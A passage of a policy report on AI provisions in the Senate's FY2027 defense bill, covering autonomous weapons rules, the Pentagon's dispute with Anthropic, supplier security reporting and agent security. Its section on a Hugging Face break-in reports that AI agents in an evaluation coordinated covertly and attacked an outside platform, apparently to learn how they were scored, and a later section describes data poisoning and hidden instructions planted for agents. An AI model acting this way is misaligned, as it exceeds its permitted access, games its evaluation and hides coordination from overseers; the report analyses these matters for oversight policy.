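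The drone's maker might still argue that the section doesn't apply, because the bill's definition leaves out a weapon that counts as autonomous solely because its terminal guidance, which steers it at the end of its flight, tracks a "target class" that an operator chose beforehand. "Air-defense radars" is a target class. The committee could fairly answer that an hour of searching is much more than terminal guidance. That answer is weaker for a missile that flies to a set place and picks one of five vehicles in its last ten seconds. One of the section's exceptions also covers terminal guidance, but only if a person designated the individual target and the weapon does not choose among several. Using that wording in the definition would close most of the gap.

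The section is much less strict about defenses such as a ship's against a salvo of missiles. It exempts operator-supervised systems that intercept sudden or massed attacks by engaging "materiel targets", which broadly means objects and not people. The exemption makes sense for individual shots, since a crew that had to approve each one could lose the ship. But it also removes both reviews and the section's operational testing, while the directive exempts such defenses from senior review but still requires testing. A crew's need for speed in battle doesn't justify skipping tests that would take place years earlier, and defensive systems can make deadly mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three crew members.

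The section expressly covers models that help validate strike targets, perhaps by comparing satellite images with intelligence reports. Such a model would probably be Level 2, because misidentifying targets would be a failure of its main function. Danger to civilians isn't part of the Level 2 test for AI tools, although it is for weapons. The department could also cite an exception for autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", but applying it to targeting software would defeat the purpose of covering that software.

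The three-year approval suits this kind of tool poorly because companies replace their models every few months. A "substantially similar variant" of an approved system would need no new review, though two versions of a language model that look alike to a buyer can make different mistakes. The testing director would have to ensure that changes get suitable tests, but Kelly's rule for unsupervised weapons, which called for new tests after any significant software update, was clearer.

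The section does not cover a model that summarizes logistics reports. This exclusion seems right for a tool that counts spare parts, but it is harder to defend if the reports contain soldiers' medical records. If the section covered the tool, those records would make it Level 2 and require a privacy assessment.

### Clauses that could weaken the section

Subsection (j) limits the section's requirements to lethal autonomous weapons and AI that supports lethal targeting, which excludes the logistics model. Software for monitoring protesters in Ohio would normally be excluded too. Department lawyers could reasonably argue that a ban counts as a "requirement", in which case the surveillance ban would cover almost nothing. The nuclear ban fits these limits more easily, since launching a nuclear weapon is plainly a lethal engagement. Negotiators could fix the problem by adding one sentence that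 applies the bans to all of the department's AI.

The secretary has to provide the design features only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the requirements for supervision, intervention and manual control apply only when "appropriate given system design". Some flexibility is necessary, because a submarine drone can't keep a constant radio link. But a contractor that leaves out a radio link to save weight or money could argue that intervention is not appropriate for its design. Requiring a written explanation for each missing feature would keep the flexibility and give reviewers something to challenge.

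Another clause protects the rapid development and deployment of military AI in "a national security crisis", conflict or war. It doesn't define a crisis, name an official who must declare one, or require notice to Congress. The United States was at war with Iran the year the committee wrote the clause, so its use would not be rare. By contrast, the FY2026 law requires a report when the directive is waived. The clause also describes the section as temporary until the technology matures, but sets no end date or test of maturity.

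### Section 1653 and human responsibility

Section 1653 is shorter than section 1647 and in some ways broader. It would give the secretary 180 days to issue regulations that keep every use of force under an identifiable human chain of command. The regulations would cover all weapons, including the missile defenses that section 1647 exempts. Afterward, investigators would have to be able to identify the people responsible.

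It also deals with automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Exercises would have to test whether commanders and operators can question or override a system. This matters most for targeting software, where a person may formally make every decision but still approve a hundred recommendations in a row. Section 1649 would support this work with a study of whether troops who rely on AI lose essential skills and how long they take to recover them.

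The regulations would require AI-enabled weapons to comply with Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive". This would codify the standard only weakly, because the department could change it by replacing the directive. The section would also require the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to write a doctrine for autonomous warfare, including fully autonomous units, but would set no deadline. Congress would get a report on compliance within 180 days, but the department would have the same 180 days to write the regulations, so the first report could contain little about how they work.

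### A smaller testing office

The Pentagon's FY2027 budget request would cut the operational testing office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Hegseth had already ordered the office in May 2025 to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. Section 1647 would give the office a large new job. Testing AI against an enemy who adapts takes repeated trials, specialized staff and realistic ranges, and the testing has to start again when the software changes.

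The director would also have little power to stop a weapon. Under section 1647, the director must ensure that systems work, but the research under secretary or another designee makes the decision before fielding. Kelly's bill would have barred the department from fielding an unsupervised autonomous weapon without the director's certificate. With that power, a small office could at least delay a weapon it had not had time to test. Under the committee's text, an overworked office would find it easier to test less thoroughly.

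### Speed or stricter limits

Supporters of faster deployment first cite competition with China and Russia. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, a summary of their bill, Coons and Reed (2026) warn that the United States could lose its military advantage if it fails to match those countries' investment. Jamming strengthens the argument for speed, because a drone that needs an operator's approval becomes useless when it loses contact. Drone makers also change their designs within weeks, while two senior reviews could take months. Price (2026) reported in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* that Hegseth has announced several efforts to get drones and AI into use faster.

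Coons and Reed reply that human oversight lets the military adopt these weapons with confidence. Troops won't rely on a weapon they distrust, and a serious accident could halt a whole program. The directive already requires two reviews for many of these weapons, so section 1647 adds less delay than its length suggests. Its renewals could become a bottleneck, but mainly if the department has too few people to carry them out, and cutting the testing office makes that more likely.

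Advocates of stricter limits doubt that people can exercise meaningful judgment at the speed AI operates. At a September hearing in Washington, critics warned that AI could produce targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Center for American Progress called for robust guardrails in the final NDAA in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). Gillibrand's bill goes furthest. It would ban most weapons that choose their own targets but allow supervised defenses against missiles.

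Opponents of a ban answer that rivals would not follow it and that people also misidentify targets, especially when tired or under fire. An autonomous weapon might kill fewer civilians than a frightened crew, but only good testing can support that claim. Kelly's certificate therefore looks like a better compromise than either a ban or the committee's text. It would let the department field autonomous weapons that work, and an official with no stake in fielding them quickly would judge whether the evidence was good enough.

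### What happened to the two sections

Neither section was law as of 7 December 2026, when the final FY2027 text was still unfinished. The full Senate had not debated them either, because Democrats blocked the bill in July. Senators who wanted to restore the warrant rule or add Kelly's certificate therefore had no chance to force a floor vote. The watchdog group POGO (2026) noted that the Senate could go into conference with only the committee's version. If negotiators drop both sections, Directive 3000.09 will remain the main rule, and the department can loosen the directive if it tells Congress within 30 days.

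## Security rules and disputes with frontier AI companies

The Pentagon buys its frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, from a few companies. On 14 July 2025 the CDAO announced contracts with four of them: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Each contract was worth up to $200 million and was meant to speed up the military's adoption of advanced AI, according to Mondaq's *AI Implications in Senate and House Committees' Versions of FY 2026 NDAA*.

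Elizabeth Warren, who sits on the committee, questioned the xAI award in a letter to Hegseth that September. About a week before the award's announcement, xAI's chatbot Grok had posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Warren also asked whether Musk had gained an unfair advantage from his time in the Trump administration. The Anthropic contract, however, ended up in court.

### The dispute with Anthropic

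Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. The department had granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Anthropic had loosened its usage policy for military customers to allow, for example, offensive cyber operations. The policy still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only contract terms, since Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical way to enforce them.

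In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all the department's AI contracts.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The department answered that the military, under elected leaders, decides how to fight within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the research under secretary, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. That would be a serious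 problem for a commander with minutes to act. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the clause. If he refused, Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

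On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The department's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Yet on 4 March Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract language and wrote that they were "very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

The committee had helped write one of the two laws, section 3252 of title 10, as part of the FY2011 defense bill. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The secretary must first find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must notify congressional committees. Hegseth sent the notices, but they did not describe any less intrusive measures the department had considered.

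Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government's whole rationale rested on a four-page memo, and that Anthropic could not alter or shut down Claude once the department had installed it. She held that the designation violated section 3252 and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The department remained free to buy its AI elsewhere. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute disagreed with the decision, arguing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vital supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

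The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader, and challenges under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to pause the designation under this law. According to MeriTalk, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military procurement during a war.

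On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read the 2018 law to cover the risk that "any person", even one with good intentions, might manipulate a product so that it stops doing what the department needs. Anthropic had no remote kill switch, but it shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the department will need new versions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law required deception or subversion. She warned that, under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

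The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the two courts disagreed about motive. The appeals majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. The ultimatum supports that finding, since Anthropic could probably have avoided the label by signing. But the refusal is a much weaker explanation for Hegseth's wider order, which would have barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for its accounts. The Justice Department conceded in Lin's court that contractors could use Claude for work outside defense, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

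The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

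### How committee members responded

Wicker and Reed tried to settle the dispute before it reached the courts. As the February deadline arrived, they joined Coons and Mitch McConnell, who chairs the defense appropriations subcommittee, in a private letter urging the two sides to resolve it. Gillibrand later called the designation a misuse of a tool meant for technology that adversaries control.

In June the committee put versions of Anthropic's two limits into section 1647 of its bill. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) connects this step to the dispute. A statute would also answer the Pentagon's best argument, because Congress, unlike a software company, has the authority to restrict what the military does.

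But Section 1647 would not change the secretary's power to exclude a supplier. Congress could narrow that power by adding Henderson's requirement of deception or subversion to the 2018 law. The Homeland Security Committee would probably want a say in any such change.

### Security and model assessment in the FY2026 law

Two months before the ultimatum, Congress had passed more general rules on the AI the department buys. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the FY2026 law. Section 1513 requires a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI, covering risks such as insider threats, poisoned training data and enemy tampering. The department must then write the standards into its contract rules, so that they bind companies that develop, store or host AI for it. The standards will also become part of the certification program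 for contractors that handle sensitive data, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI*. The committee's own FY2026 bill already included a security framework for AI purchases in July 2025, according to *Senate policy bill orders cyber framework for AI procurement* (Friedman, 2025).

The law requires the department to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Hegseth's January strategy suggests the department will favor speed, because it treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment," meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. Congress asked for a progress update on the framework by 16 June 2026. The related section 1512 required a review, by 31 August, of how the department secures its AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

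Under Section 1533, a team led by the CDAO has until June 2027 to produce a standard way of assessing the models, with rules for performance, testing, security and ethics. The department then has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Basumallik and colleagues point out that companies release new frontier models many times a year, so some of the models in use today will be out of use before anyone assesses them.

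A bigger problem is that the definition of a major system covers only systems with at least 500 users a year in the department and excludes those still in research or testing. A chatbot that 600 clerks use to draft emails would need an assessment, but a targeting model used by 40 analysts might not. Congress could fix this by adding any system that supports the use of force, however few people use it.

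The law also bans certain foreign AI, most prominently models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The department must keep the banned AI off its systems, and contractors may not use it in defense work, though officials can grant waivers for purposes such as research. The ban may be hard to enforce because DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download and modify, so a small supplier could build one into a product without the department noticing.

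### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Section 1535 of the FY2026 law requires the department to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It creates an AI Futures Steering Committee under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Its other members include the services' principal deputies, several under secretaries and the CDAO.

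The steering committee must forecast how advanced models could lead to AGI and examine how using them would affect military operations, training and budgets. It must also write a policy for evaluating and adopting such systems, with guardrails to ensure that humans still make the appropriate decisions. The committee must assess how far adversaries might get with AGI, what threats that would pose, and how the United States could counter them.

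The department had until 1 April 2026 to set up the steering committee, and the report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed or had met, though the law doesn't require the department to announce either. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a staff briefing on the plans within 60 days.

The law requires the steering committee to meet only once every three months and gives it no staff or budget. Even if it started on time, it might meet just three or four times before its report is due. Its members already have very large jobs and may leave the writing to subordinates, who can't settle a dispute between two services over who controls a new system. The steering committee continues until the end of 2027 but has no further obligations to Congress after the January report. The Senate committee could make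 better use of those 11 months by calling the steering committee's two chairs to a hearing soon after the report arrives.

### What section 1634 would require

Section 1634 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would make the largest AI suppliers report regularly on their security. It covers contractors with at least $100 million in AI contracts and $1 billion in AI research spending over three years. It also covers contractors that use such a company's model, so a small firm that built a logistics tool on Google's Gemini could have to report too.

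These companies would have three duties:

- With each bid, describe their security practices, any incidents and any concerning behavior by their models.
- Certify every 90 days.
- Report acute risks to the department within 72 hours.

The department would then have seven days to tell the two armed services committees about an acute risk, so Congress could learn of it within ten days of the start of the company's 72-hour period.

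The Anthropic dispute gives supporters a good argument for regular reports from every large supplier. The department first cleared the company for classified work, then called it a national security risk on the basis of four pages. Regular reports would give officials better evidence and let them compare companies. Discussing the FY2026 rules, Basumallik and colleagues argue that Congress should ensure standards apply uniformly to AI developers and not in reaction to events.

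The spending thresholds are easy to check, but they measure a company's size rather than what its models can do. Under the bill text from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), the defense secretary would instead designate frontier models based on their capability, scale, use or potential for misuse. That could cover a small company with a dangerous model, but it would also give the secretary more discretion. A federal judge has found that the secretary punished a supplier for its opinions, so the fixed thresholds look safer for now.

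### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, a month after the committee reported its bill, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation scored the agents.

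If section 1634 had been in force, whether it covered OpenAI would have depended on how the Defense Department valued the company's contracts. OpenAI easily passes the research threshold, and the $200 million ceiling on its 2025 contract is twice the contract threshold. But if the department counted only the money it had committed, OpenAI might have fallen short. Companies that build on OpenAI's models might then have been exempt too, because their duties depend on their supplier meeting the thresholds.

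If the section did cover OpenAI, the reporting duty for bids would have been the easiest to apply. A break-in at another company is an incident by any normal definition, and hundreds of agents coordinating in secret is concerning behavior. OpenAI would have had to describe both in its next bid. But that bid could have been months away, and the duty doesn't require a report from a company that isn't bidding. The next 90-day certification would have come by October, but its value would depend on what the company had to certify.

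Congress would have learned of the incident quickly only under the 72-hour rule, which is also the easiest to dispute. OpenAI could have argued that the agents were in a test and attacked a private company, so the military faced no acute risk. The department could have replied that it buys OpenAI's models, and that agents able to leave one supposedly isolated system might leave another. The secretary's regulations would have to settle this. They should expressly cover a supplier's internal tests, where dangerous behavior is likely to appear first. They should also count the 72 hours from when the company discovers the behavior. If the count began only once the company had decided that the risk was acute, a long internal investigation could delay the report by weeks.

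### Agents, manipulated AI and government data

Section 1642, one of three shorter sections of the FY2027 Senate bill that deal with related problems, calls for security standards for AI agents. The standards would matter most for agents that the department runs on its own networks, where an agent with a commander's login could do far more damage than a chatbot that only answers questions.

Section 1645 concerns defenses against attempts to manipulate AI. An enemy might plant false examples in the data that trains a model, or hide instructions in a document that an agent will later read. Ordinary security checks can miss these attacks because the software contains no malicious code. The subject overlaps with the FY2026 security framework. The department would do better to give suppliers one set of contract rules covering both than two separate sets.

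Section 1637 would promote competition among AI suppliers and limit their use of government data to train models. Without that limit, a company could use military records to improve a product it sells to everyone, which might expose sensitive information and would give it an advantage over later bidders. Warren and Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican on the committee, had sponsored an earlier bill with similar aims. Competition also matters to the Anthropic dispute because a department with several good suppliers can replace one that refuses its terms and has less reason to threaten it.

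### Objections from industry

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) objects to parts of the Senate bill outside the AI sections, but its arguments also apply to those sections. The Chamber says that limits on share buybacks would lead commercial companies to expect punitive conditions on defense work. It also opposes section 804, which would presume that the government has broad rights in everything a contractor delivers unless the contractor proves otherwise by clear and convincing evidence. AI developers have particular reason to worry about this presumption because their models and training methods are their most valuable secrets.

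Companies could fairly add that section 1634 would duplicate other reporting. California and New York already have reporting laws for frontier developers, so one incident could require three reports with three different deadlines. A detailed description of a company's defenses could also help a hacker who stole it from the Pentagon. Supporters can answer that these companies already handle classified work, and that a few reports cost little compared with a $100 million contract. A common form for federal and state reports would eliminate much of the duplication.

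The concern that the section would penalize companies for honest reporting is harder to answer. A company that looks carefully for bad behavior in its models will find more to report than one that barely looks. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law, the secretary might use a candid report as grounds for excluding the company that wrote it. Congress could reduce that danger by barring the department from excluding a supplier solely because of a problem the supplier reported promptly and in good faith.

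Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* describes a proposal for the House bill that would give service members, federal employees and subcontractors a protected channel for reporting AI incidents and weaknesses, and put one official in charge of tracking them. This would work well alongside section 1634, since an engineer or a sergeant may report problems that a company would prefer not to disclose.

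Sections 1634, 1637, 1642 and 1645 were still proposals as of 7 December 2026. If the final bill leaves them out, the FY2026 security framework, model assessments and ban on foreign AI will still apply, but suppliers will have no duty under section 1634 to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about an incident like the one at Hugging Face.
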